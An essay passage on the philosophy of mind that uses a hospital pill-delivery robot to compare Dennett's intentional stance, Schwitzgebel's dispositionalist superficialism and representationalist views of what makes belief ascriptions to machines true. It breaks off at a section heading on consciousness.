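# Whether a robot's behaviour or its programming makes it true that it believes and wants things

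## What is in dispute when we say that a robot believes or wants something?

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold or that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true and, if so, which facts about the machine make them true.

Suppose a robot that assists nurses on a hospital ward put a patient's pills in the second drawer on the left yesterday, and someone moved them to another drawer while it was away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the second drawer, opens it and finds nothing. A nurse explaining the trip would probably say that the robot thought the pills were there and wanted to deliver them. This case is adapted from one in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He modelled his on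 the "false belief" task from developmental psychology, in which a child has to say where a person will look for an object that somebody moved without that person seeing.

An observer can explain the robot's route by where the pills are only as long as the pills stay where the robot left them. Once they have been moved, the observer needs some other way of saying what guided the robot.

### Belief, desire and action

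Philosophers call a state *intentional* when it is about something. The word is misleading because intending to do something is only one such state, and beliefs, hopes, fears and desires are others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aiming at objects as a bow aims at targets. An intentional description uses terms such as "believes", "wants" or "knows".

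A robot's state can apparently be about pills in a drawer even when the drawer is empty, whereas its gripper can close only on pills that are there. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion of aboutness into modern philosophy in 1874, held that nothing physical exhibits anything like this. A robot is entirely physical, so if Brentano was right, the nurse's explanation is at best a figure of speech. The same difficulty arises for people if they are purely physical organisms.

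Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case, which is less demanding than the everyday word suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), people believe that they have heads and that a mug is on the desk, mostly without thinking about either. Belief is a "propositional attitude", an attitude towards what a sentence expresses. Different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when a nurse believes that the pills are in the second drawer and the patient only hopes so.

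A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be so. It differs from a belief in what philosophers call direction of fit. When the robot opens the empty drawer, its belief (if it has one) is at fault because it ought to match the ward and doesn't. Its desire that the patient should have the pills is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and the ward would have to change to satisfy it.

Neither the belief nor the desire explains the robot's trip by itself. Suppose the robot believes that going to the second drawer will get the pills to the patient, and wants the patient to have them. Unless it wants something else more, it will typically form the intention to go there. If it believed the pills were in another drawer, it would typically go to that one instead. It might also keep its belief about the second drawer but want to prevent the patient from taking a double dose, in which case it might lock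 the drawer and stay put. So no belief leads to one particular behaviour by itself. For example, someone who believes that it is raining may not take an umbrella because they like getting wet.

The nurse's explanation contains an implicit "because", but Schwitzgebel argues that this need not refer to something inside the robot that caused its behaviour. A glass breaks because it is fragile, and the slope of a curve increases because the equation is exponential. He reports that another philosopher, Krzysztof Posłajko, takes the ordinary concept of belief to require underlying mental causes. Schwitzgebel himself suspects that the ordinary concept has one strand that requires such causes and another that does not. If he is right, studying how people ordinarily talk will not settle whether belief requires them.

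One candidate for what makes the description true is the robot's *behavioural dispositions*, its standing tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt is soluble even while it is dry, and the robot is disposed to go to the second drawer even while it sits on its charging dock. A fairly sophisticated robot would have many other relevant dispositions. If a nurse asked where the pills were, it would say they were in that drawer. If it found the drawer empty, it would ask whether somebody had moved them, and start a search or call for help. At the least, it would not try to hand the patient pills it didn't have.

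The other candidate is the robot's *internal states*, meaning whatever happens between input and output: its program, its stored data or, in a system that learns, its learned weights and activations. Schwitzgebel leaves the inner workings of his robot open, but we can suppose that its memory holds an entry pairing the pills with the second drawer, and that at pill time the program looks up the entry and steers the robot to that drawer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) correspondingly distinguished structural definitions of a mental quality, which refer to the state the system is in, from behavioural definitions, which refer to what the system does or would do.

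### Useful, true, and made true

People who argue about whether the robot "really" thought the pills were there are often answering different questions: whether the description is useful, whether it is true, and what makes it true.

The easiest point to grant is that talking about a robot's beliefs is useful. Schwitzgebel expects such talk to be practically unavoidable for robots that share people's spaces, because it will help to distinguish a robot that goes straight to the relevant drawer from one that has to search for the pills. McCarthy thought it was useful even to an engineer who has the complete program. The engineer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then examine the program only closely enough to find how the machine represents that belief and what mechanism produced it. This would be a sensible way to work on the pill robot, but it would not serve every purpose. Knowing where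 the robot thinks the pills are would not help a technician find out whether the battery will last until evening.

Describing a robot as believing or wanting things can be useful even if the description isn't true. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, recalls an experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, which researchers often cite to show that people can attribute beliefs and desires to moving geometrical shapes without supposing that the shapes have minds. Datteri also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term *intentional stance* for the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett remarked that his definition of an intentional system "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that one can explain and predict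 their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Two nurses can therefore both predict that a robot will go to a particular drawer while disagreeing about whether it has a mind.

Besides simply accepting or rejecting the claim that a robot believes something, one can hold that it is false but convenient, like saying that the sun goes down. A fictionalist treats it as something like a story that people tell about the robot. A milder view compares beliefs to the equator, which is not a physical line on the ground, though we still say something true about a country's position when we say that it lies on the equator. Schwitzgebel is cautious about the literal claim. He would say that a sufficiently sophisticated robot of this kind has a *belief\**, his term for a state with the behavioural and cognitive profile of belief and no commitment to consciousness.

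McCarthy wrote that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires first deciding what information the ascription expresses about a person. If "Maria believes that the pills are in the second drawer" describes how Maria is prepared to act, a robot that is prepared to act the same way passes the test. If the sentence describes something stored in Maria's head, the robot needs a counterpart in its memory. The test therefore depends on what makes such descriptions true, for people as much as for robots.

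### What grounding is

Something *grounds* a description when it makes the description true, as distinct from being evidence for it or a reason to find it useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* lists "in virtue of" and "makes it the case that" among the everyday English phrases for this relation. The encyclopedia's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Given that they work for the company, their being on strike consists, on this occasion, in their picketing. Picketing is still not the same as striking, since drivers can also strike by following every safety regulation so carefully that work slows down. Nor does the picketing cause the strike, which was caused by something like an earlier decision about pay and benefits.

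The same distinction applies to the robot on the ward. If the robot has a belief about where the pills are, yesterday's trip to the second drawer *caused* it and today's trip is the nurse's *evidence* for it, but the belief need not consist in either trip. If the robot believed overnight, while on its charging dock, that the pills were in the drawer, it had that belief before today's trip, just as a bowl is brittle before anyone drops it.

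Evidence can also mislead. A second robot might keep no track of pills and open every drawer in turn, starting with the one nearest the door, which happens to be the second on the left. This morning it would roll to the same place as the first robot. A nurse who saw only that would have the same reason to suspect that it "thought" the pills were there, but she would be wrong. She would discover her mistake if she watched it for a few more mornings with the pills in different drawers.

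All the main views agree that a single trip is plainly not a belief. The dispute begins when the evidence is complete. Suppose the nurse knew what the first robot would do in every circumstance, including what it would say, where it would search and what would make it change course. She would then know its whole pattern of behavioural dispositions, but people could still disagree about whether having that pattern is the same thing as believing that the pills are in the drawer or only an outward sign of the belief. Someone who locates the belief in the memory entry will call the pattern excellent evidence for it, while someone who identifies the belief with the pattern will answer that there is no further state for the pattern to be evidence of.

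Both sides could accept that every robot with the right dispositions has a suitable memory entry, and vice versa, and still disagree about which of the two makes the robot a believer. When Schwitzgebel says that certain facts "determine" whether something has a belief, he means that they constitute or ground the belief, and he adds that covariance is not enough.

### Four answers

*Interpretationists*, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Its program and memory matter only through the behaviour they produce. *Dispositionalists*, such as Schwitzgebel, hold that the robot believes this if it has the dispositions typical of someone who does. Dispositionalists disagree about whether these must include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling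 surprised when the drawer is empty. *Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that the robot must contain an internal representation with the right content and use it as beliefs are used, for instance to work out how to get what it wants. A robot that behaved just as well without such a representation would only seem to have the belief. John Searle held that running a program can never by itself give a machine states that are about anything. On his view, the entry in the robot's memory has only *derived intentionality*: it is about pills only because people gave it that meaning, just as they do with a shopping list.

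Many philosophers call themselves functionalists. They hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning its typical relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states. Functionalism is compatible with more than one of these answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. Fodor combined it with representationalism and Dennett with interpretationism, and one can treat dispositionalism as a special case of functionalism that defines a belief only by what it tends to cause.

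A dispositionalist and a representationalist may agree about every detail of how the pill robot works. Both can accept that the memory entry gives the robot its dispositions, much as the bonds between a bowl's atoms make it brittle. They disagree about whether the robot needs an internal representation to believe or want something. The representationalist requires one, though not necessarily in this format. For the dispositionalist, a quite different mechanism would have been enough if it supported the same dispositions.

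The answer could also be mixed. Picketing does not fully ground the strike, since people who picket but do not work for the company are not on strike. Similarly, a robot's dispositions and something about the processing behind them might each be part of what makes it a believer.

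## If treating a robot as a rational agent predicts what it does, does it have beliefs?

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism starts from the practical problem of predicting what a complicated thing will do when we cannot follow its inner workings.

### Three ways to predict the robot

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances. His example was a chess computer, but the strategies also work for the pill robot.

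Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the robot will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A technician who sees that the battery is nearly flat can tell that the robot will stop halfway down the corridor. Dennett thought that people can predict a breakdown only by taking this stance. In principle, it would also work for every ordinary trip, but nobody could do the calculation.

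Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores most of the physics and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. A programmer who has read the pill robot's code can predict that, if nothing breaks, it will look up the pills' entry at eight o'clock and steer to the drawer listed there.

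The *intentional stance* adds the assumption that the design is good, so the robot will do what is rational given its information and goals. By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the most rational one and expect that. A nurse who has never seen the robot's code is in much the same position. She can be wrong in more ways than the programmer, because a robot that works exactly as programmed may still be badly designed.

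In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gave a procedure for making such predictions. The nurse first decides to treat the robot as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute as beliefs all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. The robot put the pills in the second drawer, so it ought to know that it left them there. It has a clock, so it ought to know that they are due. Its camera may also have picked up how many people on the ward wear glasses, but the nurse can leave this out because it is irrelevant to deliveries.

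Under the working rule, we attribute only true beliefs to the robot, but its belief about where the pills are now is false. Dennett allows for false beliefs but asks for an account of how each one arose, which he expects to consist mainly of true beliefs. Here, the robot believes the pills are still in the second drawer because it correctly believes that it put them there and that things left in drawers usually stay there, and it was away when somebody moved them.

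The nurse next works out what the robot ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with desires such as survival, food and comfort, which nobody needs a further reason to have. The nurse can start with the robot's job, which means it ought to want the patient to have the pills on time. It also ought to want whatever it believes is the best way to achieve this, such as getting to the drawer.

With a little practical reasoning, the nurse can then predict that the robot will go to the second drawer, but not its exact path or speed. Dennett counts this as an advantage, since someone who ignores such details can chain predictions over long stretches of time. Even when the strategy doesn't identify a single action, it narrows the options. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable.

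### Is there anything more to believing?

In 1971 Dennett left open whether systems that people can predict in this way "really" have beliefs. Ten years later he claimed that they do. He held that a believer is a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". It has a particular belief if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. On this view, if the nurse's predictions keep coming true in varied circumstances, the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer, and there is no further fact about whether it really does.

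This test seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett himself pointed out that one could treat the lectern he was speaking from as a rational agent. If it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He excluded the lectern because describing it this way doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour better than before. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

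Whether treating a robot as a rational agent improves predictions seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can understand a thermostat completely without supposing that it believes anything, while someone with less mechanical aptitude may find it handy to say that the thermostat thinks the room is cold. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He replied that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter, so a nurse who refuses to talk about what a robot thinks doesn't change what it thinks.

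Robert Nozick pressed the worry by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones, by tracking particles. They would no more need to treat people as rational agents than an engineer needs to treat a thermostat as one. Dennett answered that these Martians would still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker telephones to order 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had just about the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see what these movements have in common. Similarly, the pill robot can reach the drawer along either wall of the corridor, or ask a nurse to fetch the pills. A description of its wheels and circuits would give no reason to group these actions together.

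Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She repeats her husband's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near miss on the way, and is baffled that the human needed so little information.

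Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human already treats the human as having beliefs. He concluded that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with. This seems right, but it is weaker than his claim about what believing is. A representationalist can accept that the Martians miss a real pattern, and add that beliefs are whatever inside people produces that pattern.

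### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. He illustrated this with several grids of 900 black and white dots, most of them showing the same five black bars with different amounts of random interference. Transmitting any of these grids dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clean, it takes fewer bits to describe them and then list the dots that don't fit.

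For example, suppose the pill robot makes 1,000 trips, each to one of ten drawers, and staff move the pills among the drawers at random. Naming one drawer out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so listing the destination of every trip takes about 3,322 bits.

Now suppose the person receiving the list already knows where the robot last saw the pills before each trip. The robot went to that drawer on 980 trips and to a different one on the other 20. The sender can state the rule "it goes where it last saw the pills" and add the exceptions. Identifying the 20 exceptions among the 1,000 trips takes about 138 bits. Specifying which of the nine other drawers the robot went to each time takes 20 × log₂ 9, or about 63 bits. That comes to about 201 bits plus the length of the rule. Even if the rule took 100 bits to state, the whole message would be less than a tenth as long as the full list.

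The rule would still shorten the description if the robot made many more mistakes than this. With 250 exceptions, the same calculation gives about 1,600 bits, less than half the length of the full list. If the robot chose drawers at random, it would find the right one only one time in ten, and the rule would not shorten the description at all.

This shows that the trips follow a pattern, but not that the pattern is one of *belief*. The programmer could replace the rule with "it goes to the drawer whose number is in its memory" and save just as many bits. Talk of belief is more useful when the record also includes what the robot says when a nurse asks about the pills, where it searches when the drawer is empty and when it calls for help. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that words like "think" and "want" are legitimate only when they bring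 together episodes that otherwise have little in common. A versatile pill robot might meet this condition, but a thermostat, which only switches a boiler on and off, would not. Dennett's criterion would be more plausible with this condition added.

Dennett argues that talk of belief is useful even to people who can see the mechanism, and is not only a stopgap for those who cannot. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Nothing in this world is hidden or left to chance. Yet one could in principle build a computer out of patterns of cells, on the order of ten trillion cells in size, and have it play chess. Someone who wanted to know its next move could calculate the state of every cell through many thousands of steps,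 or could work out White's best move. The second method might fail if the chess program were poor or stray cells damaged the computer, but it would save an enormous amount of work even for somebody who knew all the physics.

Dennett accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose one nurse dismisses the robot's 20 unusual trips as glitches, while another notices that its battery was low on most of them and that it went to the drawer nearest its charger. The second nurse says the robot sometimes wants to save power more than to be on time. Her description is longer but leaves fewer exceptions. If both descriptions are shorter than the full list of trips, both patterns are real.

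Davidson compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for measuring the same thing. Dennett thought they could differ in substance, and even predict different actions in an important case, without any deeper fact to show which of them gave the person's real beliefs. So on his view, a robot can definitely have beliefs even if there is no complete answer to exactly which ones it has. He thought this was sometimes true of people too.

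### Believers who make mistakes

The intentional stance assumes that the robot is rational, and real believers often aren't. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011, first published 1981) argued that this leaves Dennett unable to describe ordinary mistakes. For example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid that he knew was there and could see through the window. This explanation makes sense, but an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could not know about the asteroid and fail to take it into account.

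Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had unexpected goals, and only later question their rationality. Stich replied that this is often false. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

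Dennett replied that perfect rationality is a starting point, which the interpreter revises downwards as mistakes come to light. A system need only be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter for what it is about to do. He also granted, in a passage that Stich quotes, that people learn from experience what mistakes others tend to make, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of what a rational agent would do. He did not want to write a fixed amount of error into the concept of belief, because that would be like adding a rule to chess that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

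He also appealed to evolution, which he thought had made people rational enough for the strategy to be reliable. Stich objected that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or rational. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may be better off treating all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. The appeal to evolution also doesn't apply to the pill robot, which didn't evolve and would need competent designers to make it rational.

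On Stich's own account, we judge what others believe by comparing them with ourselves, not with an ideal of rationality. We readily attribute beliefs to people who make the kinds of mistakes we make, but struggle to do so when we cannot imagine making their mistakes. He gives the example of Otto, a factory worker who must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. If Otto gave no order and explained that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we would look for a hidden motive or begin to doubt that we understood him at all.

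A robot might well make mistakes like Otto's. It might watch a nurse move the pills to the fourth drawer, correctly report that they are there, and then go to the second. For Stich, the less the robot's reasoning resembles ours, the harder it is to say what it believes. For Dennett, whether it has beliefs depends on how much the mistakes damage prediction. The nurse could treat occasional mistakes as noise, but if they were frequent and unpredictable, she would do better to stop using beliefs to predict the robot and ask the programmer instead.

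Stich seems right about how people explain mistakes, and his objection refutes the view that only an ideally rational system has beliefs. Dennett's later position doesn't require ideal rationality, because a pattern in behaviour can be real even if it has exceptions. But it explains less than Stich wants, because it counts the astronaut's slip as noise. Somebody investigating the accident would want to know what the astronaut believed and what he failed to infer from it.

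### Is a useful description therefore true?

Stich also accused Dennett of treating beliefs as mere conveniences, and he could quote Dennett's own earlier phrase "idealized fictions". Stich took beliefs to be states that help cause what people do. He thought that if the brain turned out to have no such states, there would be no beliefs.

By 1991 Dennett was comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Physicists use centres of gravity because they help to represent real forces, even though nobody could cut one out of an object. He also thought that predictive success needs explaining. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Astrologers also have an elaborate system, but nobody has got rich by betting on its predictions.

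He also argued that beliefs understood in this way would have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo. The number of passers-by who will come to believe that lunch is free is a better predictor of the crowd's size than the colour of the letters. These replies largely answer the charge that beliefs are fictions.

They don't answer an objection that Stich drew from one of Dennett's remarks. Dennett had conceded that discovering some "people" were organic puppets under the remote control of Martians would upset our views about who is a believer. Stich asked why it should, since the puppets would still do what a rational agent would do, and their neighbours could go on predicting them as before.

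The same could happen on the ward if the nurse learned that an operator in the basement had been steering the robot with a joystick. Her predictions were correct, but she would now say that the operator, not the robot, thought the pills were in the second drawer. A defender of Dennett could answer that the pattern belongs to the robot and the operator together, since the robot does nothing sensible without the radio link. That answer is reasonable, but it identifies the believer partly by what controls the behaviour, so having beliefs is not quite just a matter of being predictable from the outside.

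### What this leaves for the program and memory

Dennett thought that a believer's internal structure matters, and he used the thermostat to explain how. A thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler, though one might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so at most it "believes" that something is too much one way or the other.

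Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition requires more complicated internal workings and ties the device's states more closely to heating this room. Eventually nobody could move it to a tank or a train and expect it to work, and it becomes natural to say that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which real representation begins in the progression from the thermostat through household robots to people.

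Dennett defines believing by what an observer could predict, but he expects that only a system with a rich internal organisation will pass this test. He leaves open what form that organisation takes. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method of computation. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs.

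Fodor held that talk of beliefs succeeds because the brain contains sentence-like structures that correspond to them. Dennett thought some loose version of this would probably turn out to be true, because a finite brain that can learn almost without limit must have an efficient way to represent things, and language is our only model of one. But he regarded it as a hypothesis about how believers work, and thought that disproving it would not show that anyone lacked beliefs. A regular pattern in behaviour can also result from many small processes, none of which resembles the pattern.

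An engineer who opened the pill robot and found the memory entry would therefore have learned how the robot manages to behave like a believer. In Dennett's view, the entry could represent where the pills are only by helping to guide the robot's behaviour. If the robot never used the entry, the entry would not represent anything for the robot, however clearly the programmer had labelled it.

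## Is believing nothing more than being disposed to act and react as a believer?

Dennett tied belief to what an observer could predict. Dispositionalists leave the observer out and identify the belief with the dispositions themselves.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the picture of the mind as a ghost that works the body from inside. One of his examples was a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. For Ryle, this belief is a set of dispositions, not something further hidden behind them. The skater is ready to say that the ice is thin, to object when others deny it and to draw conclusions from it, and is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters.

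Each disposition corresponds to a conditional statement, such as "If a nurse asks where the pills are, the pill robot will name the second drawer." A belief is a bundle of such dispositions, and nobody could list them all, because the location of the pills might matter in endlessly many situations.

### Three objections to behaviourism

Philosophers have often read Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to replace all talk about minds with talk about outward behaviour. Bantegnie rejects this reading in *Dispositionalism and Realism*. Schwitzgebel (2002) also rejects it, though more tentatively, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, where he points out that Ryle allowed for silent conversations with oneself and tunes in one's head. Whatever Ryle meant, dispositional accounts went out of fashion largely because of objections to behaviourism.

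One objection to behaviourism, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that no belief leads to a particular behaviour by itself. Suppose a behaviourist defines believing that the pills are in the second drawer as going to that drawer when they are due. This definition fails for a robot that knows where the pills are but stays put because the doctor has cancelled them. The behaviourist could add "provided that it wants to deliver them", but "wants" is one of the words that the definition was supposed to replace. Defining "wants" by behaviour doesn't help either, since a robot that wants to deliver the pills will go to the second drawer only if it believes they are there.

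Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs. The reverse case is a perfect actor, who shows every sign of a mental state without being in it. Suppose the hospital uses the pill robot in a drill for new staff. The robot has recorded that the pills are in the fourth drawer, but its part is to go to the second, find it empty and ask who moved them. An ordinary drill doesn't threaten dispositionalism, because the robot would act differently once the drill was over. But suppose the robot would stay in its part whatever happened. A behaviourist has to conclude that it believes the pills are in the second drawer. Anyone who thinks it is still acting must identify what, besides behaviour, makes this true.

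Paralysis raises the opposite problem, because someone who has just become paralysed still has beliefs but can't act on them. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature incapable of any behaviour. The pill robot would be in a similar position if its motors and loudspeaker failed while its computer went on planning the next delivery.

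Part of the answer is that dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Rivers wear away the outer bank at a bend, but not when they are frozen. Schwitzgebel distinguishes excused failures from unexcused ones. He has no general rule for telling them apart, but he considers, among other things, how far the failure is likely to spread. If a technician replaced the robot's motors, it would head for the second drawer, so the breakdown doesn't count against its having the belief. If a working robot told a nurse that the pills were in the fourth drawer, without misunderstanding her or meaning to mislead her, we would expect it to go wrong in other ways too. This deals with the broken robot but not with the weather watchers, because nobody could repair them.

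### What Schwitzgebel counts as the surface

Schwitzgebel calls his position *superficialism*. In his view, whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on underlying workings such as neurons or the low-level organisation of a program. Behaviourists and interpretationists are superficialists too, but he includes more in the surface than they do. Besides behavioural dispositions, he counts *phenomenal* dispositions, or dispositions to have conscious experiences. Somebody who believes that the pills are in the second drawer will tend to feel surprised on finding it empty. He also counts *cognitive* dispositions, or dispositions to enter further mental states, such as concluding that the second drawer is not empty or forming the intention to go there.

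According to Schwitzgebel, whether someone has a belief depends on how well they match its "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. He gives the example of Geraldine, who sincerely denies to her friends that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but sees through his denials when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. He thinks she is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes it, and that once we have described what she would say, do and feel in each situation, there is no further question about what she really believes.

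A robot could also be in between believing something and not believing it. A robot that reports that the pills are in the fourth drawer but then goes to the second has some of the dispositions of each belief. A nurse who only needs it to tell the night shift where the pills are might reasonably say that it believes they are in the fourth drawer, but a patient waiting for it to bring the pills might not.

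Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. In *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), he describes an extravert as someone disposed to enjoy parties, talk a lot and seek out new people. It doesn't matter whether these dispositions come from a big "E" written in an "extraversion box" in their head or from some quite different mechanism. Similarly, we might call a robot cautious if it slows down near people and waits at blind corners, whether its programmer set one number for caution or wrote fifty separate rules.

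### Defining the states together

Schwitzgebel can answer Chisholm and Geach in two ways. One, which he took in 2002, is to give up the behaviourist's ambition of getting rid of words like "believe" and "want" altogether. If the aim is only to say when someone has a particular belief, the account can mention what else they believe and want without being circular.

For someone who does want to get rid of them, there is a technique that goes back to Frank Ramsey and that David Lewis applied to the mind. Instead of defining "believes" and then "wants", one defines the whole network of states at once. Here is a very small theory of the pill robot:

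- If the robot's camera records the pills going into a drawer, the robot comes to believe that they are in that drawer.
- If a doctor orders the pills, the robot comes to want to deliver them. If the doctor cancels the order, it stops wanting to.
- If the robot believes that the pills are in a certain drawer and a nurse asks where they are, it names that drawer.
- If it believes that the pills are in a certain drawer and wants to deliver them, it goes to that drawer when they are due.

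We can replace "believes that the pills are in drawer *n*" with *xₙ*, and "wants to deliver them" with *y*. The theory then becomes a claim with no mental words in it, namely that there are states *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and a state *y*, such that recording the pills going into drawer *n* puts the robot in *xₙ*, an order puts it in *y* and a cancellation takes it out of *y*, a robot in *xₙ* names drawer *n* when a nurse asks, and a robot in both *xₙ* and *y* goes to drawer *n* when the pills are due. To believe that the pills are in the second drawer is to be in whatever state plays the part of *x₂*, and to want to deliver them is to be in whatever state plays the part of *y*.

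The cancelled order is no longer a problem. The robot is in *x₂* but not in *y*, so it stays where it is, though it would still say "the second drawer" if a nurse asked.

The first two clauses of this theory describe what *causes* the states, which makes it a functionalist theory. Schwitzgebel defines beliefs only by what they dispose someone to do, think and feel. Functionalists such as Sydney Shoemaker thought that a definition without mental words must also mention causes, and the example suggests why. Without the clause about doctors' orders, *y* could be any state that gets a robot in *xₙ* moving, such as having its motors switched on. A dispositionalist could reply by adding more effects to the definition. For example, wanting to deliver the pills disposes a robot to call for help when the drawer is empty, but having its motors on doesn't.

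Schwitzgebel now accepts that this technique could in principle remove all the terms for cognitive dispositions, leaving a network of behaviour and conscious experience. He treats the intermediate states as placeholders, so *x₂* need not be a separate component that an engineer could find in the robot.

### Three defences of superficialism

His *intuitive* defence is that superficialism gives the right answers about particular cases. An alien might have internal workings as different from ours as possible, yet recoil from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, buy a pair only as a joke, think less of anyone who wears them, and have the feelings a person would have. Most of us, he suggests, would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If a creature were built very much like us but had none of these tendencies, we would say it doesn't believe this.

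The second creature is a problem only for those who think the right structure is enough for belief. Representationalists already require that a creature *use* its representations as beliefs are used. The alien is a harder case for them, though some imaginary cases favour their view, such as Ned Block's machine that finds every reply in an enormous stored list.

The *pragmatic* defence starts from the idea that we care what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. Suppose philosophers reserved "belief" for people with the usual internal workings and introduced "schmelief" for those who have the same dispositions but work differently inside. Trina *believes* that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan *schmelieves* it. Anyone choosing birthday presents for them would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would apply it to new acquaintances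 without knowing how they work inside. Schwitzgebel thinks that these shared dispositions are what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

A hospital with pill robots from two manufacturers would have the same need. An engineer might object that the difference between the robots matters in practice, because one that keeps a list of drawers will go wrong in different ways from one that keeps a map. But a superficialist can take this into account, because robots that would go wrong in different ways have different dispositions. Schmelief is a problem for the engineer only if the two robots would behave alike even when they failed.

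In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to people who don't live up to what they say. Daniel sincerely insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors, but his efforts to be nice to these workers are usually forced and sometimes condescending. Some philosophers would say that Daniel believes whatever he sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel thinks cases like this leave us some choice about how to use the word "belief", and that we should use it in a way that draws attention to how people live. By this standard, a robot that said the right things about the pills but did not act accordingly would not fully believe what it said.

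His *scientific* defence is a reply to critics, including Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think a scientific account of belief must describe its underlying structure. Schwitzgebel answers that such an account would cover only belief in humans, or in mammals, and that a general account should not exclude aliens or AI systems merely because they are built differently. He also doubts that anyone yet knows the right structure even for people. In 2020 he compared the situation to astronomy before Newton, when some people thought the planets rode on crystal spheres and others thought vortices carried them. It was safer then to describe how the planets moved than to define a planet as something that rides in a vortex.

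This comparison is less persuasive for the pill robot, because its engineers wrote the program and know how it works. But his other point still applies, since even a complete explanation of how this robot finds the pills would not show that every believer has to work the same way.

### Why he includes consciousness

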